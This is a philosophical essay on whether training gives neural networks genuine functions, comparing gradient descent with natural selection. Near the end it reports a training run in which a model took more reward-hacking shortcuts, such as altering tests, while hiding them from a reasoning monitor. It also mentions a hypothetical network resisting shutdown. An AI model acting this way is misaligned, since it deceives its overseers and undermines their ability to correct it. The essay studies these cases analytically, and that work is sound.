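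In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière thought it unclear whether training involved the right kind of selection, and suggested, citing Shea, that learning might be enough. In a 2026 summary of the published version, they are less hesitant and describe further training as selecting the states that help a model give accurate answers. They also suggest that text prediction alone is sometimes enough. If developers train a model only to predict legal moves in a board game, the model may come to keep track of the pieces because this helps it predict the next move. Researchers have found models that encode the positions of the pieces, and this encoding affects the moves they predict. That effect is better evidence than a correlation between internal states and the board, because it shows that the model uses the information.

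Coelho Mollo and Millière also argued in an earlier paper that a few examples in a prompt could give a model a temporary function, such as matching colour words to numerical codes. This is harder to accept on the selected-effects account, because a prompt leaves the weights unchanged and the model keeps nothing it learned from the prompt after the exchange ends. They reply that this kind of learning resembles gradient descent closely enough to count.

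Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies teleosemantics to a much simpler case. An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word inside a network. Mallory's example is Word2Vec, one of the first widely used methods for producing embeddings. The method adjusts each word's numbers so that they help to predict which words occur near one another, and words with similar neighbours end up with similar numbers. According to Mallory, an embedding represents facts about the contexts in which a word appears. The embedding for "cat" would therefore carry information about the company that the word "cat" keeps, rather than about cats. Mallory also argues that embeddings both describe and direct. (Millikan's usual examples of such double-sided signals include a hen's call to her chicks, which indicates that there is food and also tells them to come.)

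The abstract of *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* presents a similar view of language models. Before further training, their internal states represent statistics about which words occur together. Training on people's judgements then redirects those states towards representing what people believe, which isn't quite the same as what is true. This is a difficulty for Coelho Mollo and Millière, because people who rank a model's answers can only reward what they think is true.

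Reinforcement learning is closer to the rat's case, because the network's own actions produce the feedback. Suppose that part of a game-playing network such as DQN tracks the ball in a tennis game. Moves that depend on this part earn more points, so training strengthens the connections that use it. The case for saying that this part has a function is then much the same as for the rat's surviving synapse. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point about recent robot models that learn from images, instructions and records of movement together. Some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot choose actions that change its surroundings in the right way.

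*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues against using training history to identify a component's function. It accepts that this history can account for malfunction and misrepresentation, but argues that researchers who study a model's internal states mostly want to know how those states help with the model's current tasks. On this view, a component's function depends on what people now use the system for. This approach may well suit the researchers' purposes better, but it doesn't show that selected functions don't exist, and those are the functions that matter if training gave a model a tendency nobody intended.

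### Flies or small dark dots?

A frog will snap at a fly, but also at a small dark pellet that moves past in the right way. In ancestral frogs, the detector that triggers the tongue responded to small dark moving things. Most of these were flies, and eating flies kept the frogs alive. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether the detector's function is to find flies, food or small dark moving dots. Snapping at a pellet is a mistake if the function is to find flies, but if it is to find dots, the detector has worked perfectly even though the frog gets no food.

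Some possible answers are easy to rule out by asking which property caused the selection. Elliott Sober described a toy with holes that let only the smallest balls fall through. If the smallest balls are all green, only green balls fall through, but they do so because of their size. In the same way, natural selection favoured hearts for their pumping and not for their noise. But this test can't decide between flies and dots, because both helped cause the frogs' success. The dark shape set off the tongue, and the fly supplied the food.

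Garson and Papineau discuss the same dispute in the case of the rat. On the more common view, which they associate with Millikan, the surviving synapse represents something edible, because feeding succeeds only if the thing is edible. Neander would say that it represents something red, because red things set it off. The two sides disagree about what the synapse represents, but they agree that it has the function of causing feeding.

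The same uncertainty can matter a great deal in a network. A chatbot that learned from human rankings might have the function of telling the truth, or of telling people what they already believe. The two usually lead to the same answer, but the answers differ when the raters are wrong, and developers can look for such cases in their records. If training regularly rewarded popular errors, agreement with the raters is a better explanation than truth for what training kept.

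Even a complete record of training can leave open which function a policy has and what it will do in new conditions. If a video game always puts the coin at the right-hand end of the level, every success at reaching the coin is also a success at moving right. The record then gives no reason to say that the policy has one of these functions rather than the other, and the difference will show only when someone moves the coin.

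### A duplicate with no history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning killing him in a swamp and, by chance, turning a nearby dead tree into an exact physical duplicate of him. The duplicate, known as Swampman, walks home and greets Davidson's friends. His heart pumps blood as well as Davidson's did, but he has no ancestors. On the selected-effects account, his heart therefore has no function, and if it stopped, that would not strictly be a malfunction. Many people find this absurd, since a doctor would treat him like anyone else.

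In a similar case for a network, the random starting weights could, by chance, exactly match the weights of a trained chatbot. The untrained network would answer every question just as the chatbot does, but its induction head would lack the selected function that the identical head in the chatbot has. The head in an ordinary copy of the chatbot would have that function, because the copy's weights are a result of the training.

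Defenders of the account usually accept the result. Garson treats the account as a theoretical definition, like the statement that water is H2O. Such a definition should fit how biologists generally use the word "function", but it doesn't have to match everyone's intuitions about impossible cases. A liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical make-up wouldn't be water, even if people found that surprising. Swampman would also start to acquire functions on Garson's theory as soon as his brain kept some synapses over others because of what they did.

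This is a reasonable defence of a theory about functions, but it also limits what we can learn about danger from functions. If the trained network would resist being switched off, so would its accidental twin, because the two have the same weights and respond to every input in the same way. Training explains how a tendency to resist arose, but what the network does after that depends on its weights and its circumstances.

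### Does the account assume a body?

A critic might suspect that the selected-effects account, which philosophers developed for living things, works only because it already assumes bodily needs. The suspicion fits some versions well. Neander's definition refers to organisms and to their ancestors' success in passing on genes. Wright's "virtue" has to be good for something, and in biology that usually means good for survival or reproduction. Even Coelho Mollo and Millière, in their 2026 summary, require that an internal state was kept because it helped the *system* to persist or reproduce. That requirement doesn't quite fit their own main example, in which developers train a chatbot to be accurate. The useful internal states persist, but the chatbot didn't need them to keep existing.

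The critic has a better argument from animal learning. The rat's brain kept a synapse because the rat got food, and food works as a reward because rats need it. On this view, the result counts as a success only because the rat has needs; otherwise its brain would merely have changed. A network's survival, by contrast, doesn't depend on the feedback it gets.

But Garson accepts that learning can also give a part a function that harms the body. On his view, a brain's reward system, which evolved to pursue things like food and sex, can acquire the function of pursuing cocaine instead, and an antibody can acquire the function of attacking healthy tissue. If he is right, the standard of success can't simply be what the animal needs. His definition of a function refers only to what caused the part to last, so it applies even though cocaine works only by taking over a system that evolved to meet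 needs. He even suggests that social institutions, which have no bodies, might acquire functions this way.

Garson excludes rocks largely because biologists don't talk about rocks as if they could malfunction. But biologists may talk that way simply because rocks aren't alive, and machines aren't alive either. His test of common resources doesn't mention life, so it can exclude rocks on principle without excluding machines. But it isn't obvious what resources the parts of a network share. Once one attention head has learned to copy names, there is less error left for another head to remove by doing the same thing, so the heads could be said to compete for the remaining error, though error isn't used up in quite the way food is. Anyone who thinks this stretches the word "resource" too far can still follow Shea, whose account of learning from feedback requires neither rivals nor resources.

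## Is gradient descent enough like natural selection?

Natural selection requires variation, differential success and inheritance. Organisms differ, some leave more offspring because of how they differ, and the offspring resemble their parents.

Gradient descent has something like inheritance, because each step starts with the weights left by the last step and usually changes them only slightly. Variation is harder to find, because a training run normally has only one set of weights at a time. (Companies also choose among finished models, but that is a different kind of selection.) In the example of the network with a single weight, the training program raised the weight from 1 to 1.8 because it calculated that a higher weight would lower the error. It did not run networks with weights of 0.9 and 1.1 and keep the better one. Since there was only one version of the network at a time, there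 was also no competition between versions.

Mutations also arise whether or not they help, and their effects then determine whether they spread, whereas each gradient step is calculated to lower the error. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) raises this difference as an objection to its own view that gradient descent is cumulative selection on a network's weights.

This matters because the selected-effects account refers to what earlier parts actually did, while the slope of the error describes how the error would change if a weight changed. If a connection grew because a stronger one *would* work better, its history seems less like a heart's than like that of a beam made thicker because an engineer calculated in advance that the bridge would need it.

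### Rivals inside one network

This worry looks serious in the one-weight network. The slope there is 2 × (output − correct output) × input, so the earlier figure of −16 was 2 × (2 − 6) × 2. If the weight starts at 0, the connection contributes nothing to the output, yet the slope is −24, and a step size of 0.05 raises the weight to 1.2. As the connection becomes more useful, the slope moves toward zero and the weight grows more slowly. So the weight can't be growing because the connection was useful in the past.

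Past usefulness does help explain why the weight stays near 3 once it gets there. A weight rarely stays fixed during training, because different examples pull it in slightly different directions. If the weight falls to 2.5, the output for an input of 2 is 5 instead of 6, and the next step raises the weight to 2.7. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. At a rate of 0.1 percent per step, a connection that made no difference to the error would lose half its strength in about 700 steps. A useful connection lasts because the error rises when it weakens, and training then restores it. This resembles the selection that maintains a trait by removing harmful mutations.

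Networks with several layers come closer still to natural selection. Suppose a useful signal reaches the output through two weights in a row, so the strength of the route is their product. The slope for each weight then includes the other weight as a factor. If both weights are 0.1, the route has a strength of 0.01. If the next step raises each weight by half the value of the other, both rise to 0.15 and the strength of the route rises to 0.0225. Another route that carries the same signal, with both weights at 0.2, goes from 0.04 to 0.09.

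Both routes have grown by a factor of 2.25, just as two populations with the same birth rate grow in proportion to their size. A route that carried a useless signal would not grow, on average. Training can strengthen only existing routes in this case, because if both weights in a route are 0, both slopes are also 0 and the route never grows, however useful it would have been. The routes also compete, since they all stop growing once the error is gone.

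*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the random starting weights as the variation on which gradient descent acts, strengthening the patterns that reduce the error and weakening the rest. *What are Neural Networks made of?* (2019) suggests that new variation might come from random combinations of features that training has already strengthened. These combinations used to be noise, but now become candidates for more complex features.

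*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) compares training to artificial selection, in which "weight configurations that reduce prediction error are more likely to be retained". This is not quite right, because each step replaces the whole configuration with a new one. But training can keep a feature or a route through the network. It may be hard to say exactly which features competed, since the same weight usually belongs to many routes.

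### A population that moves like a single network

Selection and gradient descent can also produce nearly the same change even if nothing inside the network competes. Suppose half the finches on an island have beaks 9 millimetres deep and the other half have beaks 11 millimetres deep. The deep-beaked birds leave 1.05 times the average number of offspring, and the others leave 0.95 times. If offspring have the same beak depth as their parents, the average depth rises from 10 to 10.05 millimetres in the next generation. This increase of 0.05 millimetres equals the variance in beak depth (1 square millimetre) times the slope of relative fitness (0.05 per millimetre).

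The same rule holds approximately for any inherited trait, as long as the population varies so little that fitness is nearly a straight line across it:

change in the mean ≈ variance × slope of the logarithm of fitness

The logarithm comes in because only relative fitness matters. If every finch had twice as many offspring, the average beak would shift by the same amount. Now suppose that a network's fitness is *e* to the power of minus its error. The logarithm of fitness is then minus the error, and the rule becomes:

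change in the mean ≈ −variance × slope of the error

This is a gradient step, with the variance as the step size.

Suppose a network has only one weight, w, and its error is (w − 3)²/2. Suppose also that the weights in a population of these networks follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance V. Selection moves the mean to 3V/(1 + V). The slope of the error at 0 is −3, so a gradient step of size V moves a single weight from 0 to 3V.

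| Variance or step size | Mean after selection | Weight after a gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0297 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 (3/11) | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 |

The two results differ by about 1 percent when the variance is 0.01 and by about 10 percent when it is 0.1. With a step size of 2, the gradient step overshoots the best value, 3, and lands at 6, because it uses only the slope at 0. The population doesn't overshoot, because it already contains networks with weights well above 3, and they have low fitness.

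Selection also reduces the variation it acts on. After one round, a variance of 0.1 falls to about 0.091, which makes the next shift smaller. After ten rounds without mutation, the mean reaches 1.5, while ten gradient steps of size 0.1 bring a single weight to about 1.95. If mutation restored the variance to 0.1 after each round, the population mean would reach about 1.84.

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the comparison to most of the methods that engineers use to train networks. The Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, divides any change in an average into a part due to some individuals multiplying more than others and a part due to the individuals themselves changing. Frank derives from it a law of this form:

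change = metric × force + bias + noise

The force is usually the slope of performance. The metric determines how far a given force moves each trait. In a population, the metric consists of the variances and covariances of the traits, and in plain gradient descent it is the step size. The bias includes momentum, which keeps a weight moving in the direction of earlier steps. The law still holds when a population shrinks to a single point, because the slope at that point replaces the slope across many individuals.

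Frank also notes that natural selection can't change a trait that doesn't vary among the animals in a population, however great the benefit would be. Engineers don't face this limit, because they can choose the metric. He calls training on batches of examples a "quasi-population" method, because it averages the slopes from a sample. But the sample consists of training examples, not rival networks.

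Frank describes his law as a way of dividing change into parts, not an empirical hypothesis. It also covers Newton's method for finding the peak of a curve and Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities based on evidence. A process can therefore fit the law without being a kind of natural selection.

### Mutation without a population

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, compared gradient descent with a method that does try out real alternatives. The method works on a single network:

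1. Measure the network's error.
2. Add a small random number to every weight and measure the error again.
3. If the error has not risen, keep the change. If it has risen, keep the change with a probability that falls as the rise gets larger, and otherwise return to the old weights.
4. Repeat from step 2.

The random numbers are as likely to push a weight up as down, but the method rejects only changes that raise the error. The weights therefore drift towards lower error, and they drift faster where the slope is steep, because a move in the wrong direction raises the error more there. Whitelam and colleagues proved that, in the limit of very small mutations, the average drift is the same as gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2, where σ² is the variance of the random numbers and β measures how strictly the method rejects changes that raise the error.

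For example, if σ is 0.01 and β is 10, the equivalent step size is 0.0005. Where the slope is −3, the weight rises by an average of 0.0015 per attempt, while a typical random push is about 0.01. A single run is therefore very noisy, and the match appears only when many runs are averaged. If the method rejects every harmful change, the average drift still follows the slope, but its speed no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

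Whitelam and colleagues tested this on a network with 90 adjustable numbers that learned to reproduce a sine wave. Individual evolutionary runs scattered around the path of gradient descent, but the average of 1,000 runs stayed close to it, apart from some differences in the largest weights. The match was similar for a deeper network with 7,489 adjustable numbers, averaged over 100 runs. Both networks are tiny by today's standards, although the proof applies to networks of any size or layout. The match failed when the mutations were too large, and the proof doesn't cover more elaborate evolutionary methods, such as those in which several networks exchange information.

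This shows that selection can reach nearly the same weights as gradient descent without a large population. It needs only one network and a series of mutated copies, each of which either replaces the current network or is discarded. But the two methods have different histories. Selection actually ran the mutated copies and discarded many of them, while gradient descent used no such copies. If an accidental duplicate of a chatbot has no selected functions, then arriving at the weights that selection would have produced isn't enough to show that gradient descent creates functions.

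The proof also adapts an older result from physics, in which the same equations describe a particle drifting under a force while being knocked about at random. The particle tends to move towards lower energy, just as the weights move towards lower error, but nobody thinks the particle's position has a function.

### Reinforcement learning tries real alternatives

In reinforcement learning, the alternatives do exist. A network learning a game may move left one time and right another in the same position, and each move produces its own reward. Developers training a language model to write code may have it produce several answers to one problem, test them all, and make the answers that did better than average more likely.

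Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, worked out how close this comes to evolution for a very simple learner. The learner chooses among several actions with certain probabilities and receives a payoff between 0 and 1. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives the rule for what happens next. If the chosen action had probability p, its new probability is:

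p + step size × payoff × (1 − p)

The probabilities of the other actions all shrink by the same fraction, so that the total stays at 1.

Suppose that going left gives a reward of 0.8 and going right gives 0.4, that the learner starts with a probability of 0.5 for each, and that the step size is 0.1. If it goes left, the probability of left rises to 0.54. If it goes right, the probability of left falls to 0.48. Each happens half the time, so on average the probability of left rises to 0.51. Going right is rewarded too, so it also becomes more likely each time the learner tries it. It becomes less likely on average only because the reward for going left is larger.

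Biologists describe a similar contest between types of organism with the replicator equation:

growth of a type's share = its share × (its payoff − the average payoff)

If half of a population goes left, the average payoff is 0.6, and the equation gives 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.1. Multiplying this by the step size of 0.1 gives 0.01, which equals the learner's average gain. Börgers and Sarin proved that, under certain conditions, the learner's probabilities follow the replicator equation as the steps become very small. When those conditions fail, another effect, which they call probability matching, also affects the probabilities. In the published version, they call the result "a non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory".

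The probabilities a learner assigns to its actions compete in a clear sense, although they are not counts of organisms. They must add up to 1, so one action's probability can rise only if others fall. Garson requires rivals to use a common resource, and these probabilities fit that requirement better than attention heads do.

Real systems follow more complicated rules. DQN uses Q-learning, which adjusts estimates of future reward instead of adjusting action probabilities directly. Garrido-Merchán describes a version of Q-learning whose small-step limit combines the replicator equation with a term that acts like mutation. That term comes from exploration, which keeps the learner trying actions that currently look worse. The result is only approximate for ordinary Q-learning. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) notes that the early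 results mostly concern one-shot games, in which an action earns a payoff but doesn't change the situation. Atari games differ because an action usually changes the situation.

Networks commonly score each action and convert the scores into probabilities. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that ordinary gradient steps on these scores resemble the replicator equation but don't quite match it. A rare action's score changes slowly, and each change has little effect on the action's probability. With two actions and the same step size, a better action that the learner takes 1 percent of the time would spread about fifty times more slowly than the replicator equation predicts.

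The match becomes exact with natural gradient, a method in which the size of a training step is measured by how much it changes the probabilities. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) applies this idea to neural networks. The equivalence with standard replicator dynamics holds when the learner has a separate score for every action in every situation. In a network, the same weights affect many situations, so a change that improves one action can alter others.

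The likeness between evolution and reinforcement learning also depends on step size. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, compared a biological model, a model of imitation and a learning algorithm that all follow the replicator equation when the steps are very small. With larger steps, the three could behave very differently, even in simple games with two choices. The likeness is therefore closest for simple learners that take small steps. The alternatives really occur whether or not any of these conditions hold.

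### Does learning have to be selection?

Papineau suggested that learned beliefs get their functions because learning is a selection process. Justine Kingsbury argued in reply in 2008 that many kinds of learning are not selection. In her view, selection requires repeated cycles in which varied things copy themselves, and some make more copies than others because of how they interact with their environment.

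Kingsbury allowed that some learning may qualify. A pigeon in a box tries various things, gets food when it happens to peck a button, and gradually pecks the button more often. The pecks might form a line of descent even though each comes from some state of the pigeon and not directly from the peck before it. A mother's heart and her child's heart belong to one line of descent, although the first doesn't directly produce the second. She also imagined a gardener who spends five years learning to grow tomatoes, dropping the ideas that fail and modifying those that work. Even this comparison is awkward at the end, because the winning idea stops producing new versions and becomes a belief.

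Someone who reads in a book that Paris is the capital of France doesn't try out Paris and Lyon and keep whichever works better, and may never have considered an alternative. People acquire many beliefs this way, so Kingsbury concluded that selection can't explain in general how beliefs get functions.

By this standard, reinforcement learning resembles the pigeon's case, while supervised learning looks more like reading the book, because the feedback gives the right answer. A chatbot's habits from reinforcement learning might then have selected functions, while an induction head that formed during next-word prediction had none. But the comparison with the book is misleading, because the label "panda" specifies the network's output but not the internal features that produce it. Training has to find those features, and it keeps them only if they go on reducing the error over many photographs.

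The similarity that matters to Butlin is that learning and natural selection both make things persist because of their effects. He doesn't require learning to be a form of selection. In his analogy, which he grants is "not perfect", the learning system corresponds to the population, and its features, such as combinations of weights, correspond to the organisms' traits. Just as traits affect how many offspring organisms leave, features affect the feedback that the system's outputs receive, and that feedback determines which features last and which change. Butlin adds that learning mechanisms have functions, because they evolved or someone designed them, and he thinks this makes it more plausible that their products have functions too.

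Shea lists natural selection and learning as separate sources of function. He includes learning because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that can bring about the same outcome in varied conditions. The leak in Boorse's gas hose also lasts because of its effects, since the gas knocks out the scientist who would have fixed it, but the leak doesn't build anything. Without that difference, leaving it off the list might look arbitrary.

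The mathematical similarity gives Butlin and Shea some support, because it shows that a process without a population can adapt a system in much the same way as selection among rivals. But it can't show that the process creates functions, because similar equations also describe Bayesian updating and the drifting particle. A network differs from the particle because feedback on its outputs determines which of its features last, whereas a force just pushes the particle.

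A connection that has just begun to grow may not yet have a selected function, since nothing it has done explains why it is there. An induction head that training has maintained over millions of examples is a much better candidate. Kingsbury could still say the head isn't a product of selection, because nothing copied it, but Garson and Papineau's reply that copying isn't essential applies here too.

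## Do these functions belong to the system or to its designers?

An induction head copies words because copying lowered the error, but engineers decided how to measure the error and which text to train on. A critic can therefore accept that training gives a network functions and still say that they all come from people, as a camera's function does. Jaeger takes this view of algorithms in general. He thinks their goals are imposed from outside by people.

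### How tools get their functions

Philosophers disagree about what gives an artefact its function. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) lists several candidates: the designers' intentions, the users' practices and goals, the artefact's role in a larger system, and its history of selection and use. For an ordinary corkscrew, all of these give the same function, opening bottles. But suppose the first corkscrew ever built was the wrong shape and never opened anything. It would still be a bad corkscrew, and only its maker's intention seems to explain why, since it would have no history and no users.

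Millikan can explain the bad corkscrew while still basing functions on selection. She distinguishes direct proper functions, which a thing has because its own ancestors did something that got them copied, from derived proper functions, which it gets from whatever produced it. Roloff's explanation begins with Millikan's example of a chameleon. The mechanism that colours the chameleon's skin has the function of matching whatever the animal is sitting on. When the chameleon sits on a green leaf, the mechanism temporarily has the function of making the skin green. The same would hold for a shade that no chameleon had ever sat on, so an old function can produce a new one without any new selection.

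A honeybee that has found nectar performs a dance whose angle indicates where the nectar is. The mechanism behind the dance has the function of matching the dance to the nectar's position and thereby sending other bees there. If the nectar is to the southeast, that dance has the derived function of sending bees southeast, even if no bee has ever danced it before. The dance gets only the functions that the mechanism performs through it, not any unrelated ones the mechanism may have.

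Millikan treats tools in much the same way. An intention has the function of bringing about what the person intends, and a tool made to carry it out derives its function from that intention. That is why the useless corkscrew was for opening bottles. A tool whose design people kept copying because it worked also has its function directly, from the design's history. Garson suspected that Millikan had added derived functions just to cover cases her main theory left out. Roloff answers that they follow from ordinary functions the theory already includes, those of producing one thing that fits another.

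One object can have functions of both kinds, and they can conflict. Suppose a bee mistakenly dances for the northeast when the nectar is to the southeast. The dance is supposed to send other bees to the nectar, because that is the function of the mechanism that produced it. But it is also supposed to send them northeast, where its angle points, because it belongs to a long line of dances that bees have followed. A trained network's functions can conflict in a similar way. Its intended function comes from the engineers, while its selected function depends on what lowered the error or earned reward. When training goes well, the two agree, which makes it hard to test the critic's claim that all the network's functions are borrowed from the engineers.

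### The coin machine and the sleeper

The critic also assumes that people's own purposes are not borrowed. Dennett (1988) denied this in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*. He began with a drinks machine that takes American quarters. A quarter puts a device inside the machine into a certain state, and the customer gets a drink. A metal slug of the right size and weight puts the device into the same state. Most people would call that a mistake, and it is one because the makers and owners wanted the device to detect quarters, not because of the device's physics.

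Panama has a coin, the quarter-balboa, with the same weight, thickness, diameter and composition as the American quarter. If someone installs a device built to accept American quarters in a Panamanian drinks machine, it works unchanged, but accepting an American quarter is now a mistake. Developers can change a chatbot's intended function just as easily. If a company takes a model trained to answer customers' questions and uses it to sort spam, that decision changes the model's intended function but not the selected functions of its parts, which come from training.

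Dennett then imagined someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and has a capsule that can keep a sleeper alive until then. The capsule will need energy and protection for centuries. A fixed building could not move if its power supply failed or someone wanted the land, so the sleeper puts the capsule inside a robot that can move about, look for energy and avoid danger. Nobody can foresee what the robot will meet, so it has to work out plans of its own. Other sleepers may have built robots too, and the robot may need to bargain with these or compete with them for fuel. Some of its projects could last for decades and turn out badly for the sleeper. Another robot might persuade it to give up its mission.

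Dennett pointed out that this story closely resembles Richard Dawkins's description of animals as survival machines for their genes. Natural selection built human bodies and brains because they helped genes to last. If the robot's purposes, however elaborate, are really the sleeper's because it was built for the sleeper's survival, then our purposes are borrowed from our genes in the same way. Dennett accepted that our purposes are derived, but he thought they are still real and that nothing has purposes of a more basic kind.

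In *Postscript, 1994*, he recalled being "initially dumfounded" that philosophers had dismissed this suggestion as too radical, since the biology behind it isn't controversial. But the inference that our purposes are borrowed because selection built us is controversial.

### Nobody intended us

The best answer to Dennett is that a purpose can be borrowed only from someone who had it first. The robot's purpose came from the sleeper, who wanted to survive and built the robot for that. Genes don't want anything, and natural selection has no plan. If nobody had a purpose in making us, our purposes can't be borrowed, so they are our own.

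This answer distinguishes people from Dennett's robot, but it gives less support than it seems to for the claim that machines have no purposes of their own. If a purpose is borrowed only when someone else had it first, then a tendency that training produced and nobody intended isn't borrowed.

Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, attacks Dennett's comparison on different grounds. He grants that evolution's lack of a plan would not weaken Dennett's case if selection explained our minds the way a programmer's design explains a computer, but he argues that it doesn't. An outside cause isn't enough to make a property derived. Nanay's shirt was white partly because he had avoided dripping coffee on it that morning, but nobody would call its colour derived. A computer depends much more closely on its programmer, because being designed to do a calculation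 is enough to give it that function.

Selection, by contrast, acted on the hearts of a person's ancestors, not on the person's own heart. The explanation therefore needs a way to class all these hearts as one type. Sorting organs by function would be circular, since function is what needs explaining. Sorting them by shape would leave out malformed hearts. Sorting them by descent would group an eagle's wing with the foreleg of an ancient amphibian. The obvious way to separate the wing from the foreleg is to say that selection came to favour something new, but that relies on function again.

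A supporter of the selected-effects account could answer that we can trace the line of forelimbs down to the eagle and ask which effects kept them in the population at each stage, without first classifying the wing. But even if Nanay is right about hearts, his difficulty hardly arises for a network. Training strengthened the induction head itself, so the history and the function concern the same object, as they do with a handmade corkscrew. Yet no engineer planned the head, just as no one planned the heart. Nanay's example was a computer whose programmer decides what it does. He noted that some AI systems could already acquire impressive abilities without built-in routines, and that this made it more promising to deny that a computer's purposes are derived at all.

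### Does a sheepdog's herding belong to the dog?

Bred animals have both a history of selection and breeders with a purpose. For centuries, shepherds bred from the dogs that worked sheep best. A border collie crouches, stares and circles a flock, much as a wolf does when it hunts, but seldom goes on to kill. If a function belongs to whoever intended it, the function of the collie's herding belongs to the shepherds, not to the collie.

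A collie's herding seems to be the dog's own function, or at least not only its breeders'. Many collies try to round up ducks, children or cyclists, which no shepherd asked for. The shepherds' intentions could also have been quite different without changing the dog. Darwin described what he called unconscious selection, in which people breed from their best animals with no thought of changing the breed. Suppose one line of collies came from careful planning and another from farmers who simply fed the dogs they found useful. If the same dogs had bred in both cases, the puppies would be identical, so it would be odd to say that herding belongs to the breeders in one litter and to the dogs in the other.

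The critic can reply that a collie was never just a product of breeding. Its wolf ancestors already hunted for themselves, and shepherds redirected a drive that was there, whereas a network starts from random weights. This is a fair point. The sheepdog shows that a breeder's intention doesn't stop a trait from belonging to an animal, but it can't show that selection alone would be enough to make a trait belong to a machine. (Whether trained systems will turn out as manageable as dogs is a separate matter.)

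A function can also belong to a system in the sense of benefiting it, and whether it does may vary from trait to trait. A modern dairy cow gives far more milk than her calf could drink, because farmers bred from the cows that gave the most. The extra milk is for people, and producing it can wear her out. On the selected-effects account, producing that much milk is a function of her udder, even though it doesn't benefit her.

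Breeders also get traits they didn't intend. A farmer who wants a productive flock might breed from the hen that lays the most eggs in each cage. If a hen can lay more by driving her neighbours away from the food, this selects for bullying, and the flock as a whole may lay less. The bullying has a selected function, to get the bully more food, even though it defeats the farmer's purpose.

### A penalty on the wrong text

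In October 2026, Google reported a case like the farmer's from its own training. Models sometimes earn reward without doing the task properly, for example by changing a test so that faulty code passes. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers use this text to look for such shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning.

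Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the figures for a small run that didn't contribute to any released model. During training, words related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention shortcuts less.

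If the 26 percent rise fairly measures the shortcuts themselves, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80.

In an invented example of how training might do this, an honest attempt succeeds half the time, a shortcut succeeds nine times in ten, success earns a reward of 1, and any mention of a shortcut reduces the reward by 0.6.

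| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.5 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 0.3 |
| Takes a shortcut silently | 0.9 |

The penalty makes open shortcuts worse than honest work, as the developers would want, but silent shortcuts remain the best choice. Training will make silent shortcuts more common as long as the model sometimes happens to take one. A penalty that caught every shortcut, mentioned or not, would also reduce the last figure to 0.3, and honest work would then be the best choice.

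Google wanted the penalty to make shortcuts rarer. Training can't have selected the model's silence about shortcuts for that effect, because the silence didn't make them rarer. The safest description of the selected function is "leaving out talk of shortcuts", since that is how the model's reasoning escaped the penalty. "Avoiding the penalty" is also defensible, just as a frog's detector might be for finding food rather than small dark dots. Dennett thought that when two such descriptions fit equally well, no further fact settles which is right.

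Calling the function "deceiving the developers" goes beyond the evidence. Deception would be the selected function only if misleading people earned the better feedback, but a penalty on text affects training whether or not anyone reads the text and is misled. The shortcuts probably have a separate explanation, since they earned reward for completing tasks, and training might have strengthened them without any penalty.

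Developers already describe this danger in terms of selection. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a researcher recommends putting as little "selection pressure" as possible on a model's written reasoning, since the model may otherwise learn to trick whatever grades that reasoning. The researcher's team rewarded only outcomes during reinforcement learning, but admits that earlier supervised learning put some pressure on the reasoning.

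### What can the critic say about the silence?

What the model's silence did during training explains why this habit spread while others died out. Someone who thinks that all of a network's functions are borrowed from its designers could call the silence a malfunction, and by Google's standard it was one, because the model did what its makers didn't want. But calling it a malfunction doesn't explain why the habit spread.

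One could also say that the silence is borrowed from the penalty as Google actually applied it, whatever Google meant by it. "Borrowed" then means only that something outside the network shaped the silence, not that someone else had the purpose first. Outside conditions shaped hearts too, which owe their functions to the environments in which earlier animals lived. Nanay's white shirt example also shows that such dependence proves little.

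A more careful critic could use Millikan's derived functions. Engineers build a training procedure to fit a network to whatever reward they supply, just as a chameleon's skin has the function of matching whatever surface it is on. A mistaken penalty is like an unusual surface, and the silence derives its function from the procedure, which derives its own from the engineers. Roloff similarly argues that the brain's learning mechanisms still produce things with derived functions when drugs hijack them. This argument connects the silence to people's intentions, but only to their general aim of fitting the network to the reward. Nobody had the specific aim of keeping shortcuts out of the reasoning, so that aim can't be derived from anyone's intentions.

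The sources of a function can also separate without any accident. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a bank whose network, SmartCredit, rates applicants from 1 to 1,000. It gives an applicant called Lucie a very poor score of 550, and the bank refuses her a mortgage. Lucie asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. Engineers had trained SmartCredit on millions of old cases, comparing its output for each with a human assessor's score. With different training data, the same starting network could have learned to judge people's political affiliation or guess their favourite films.

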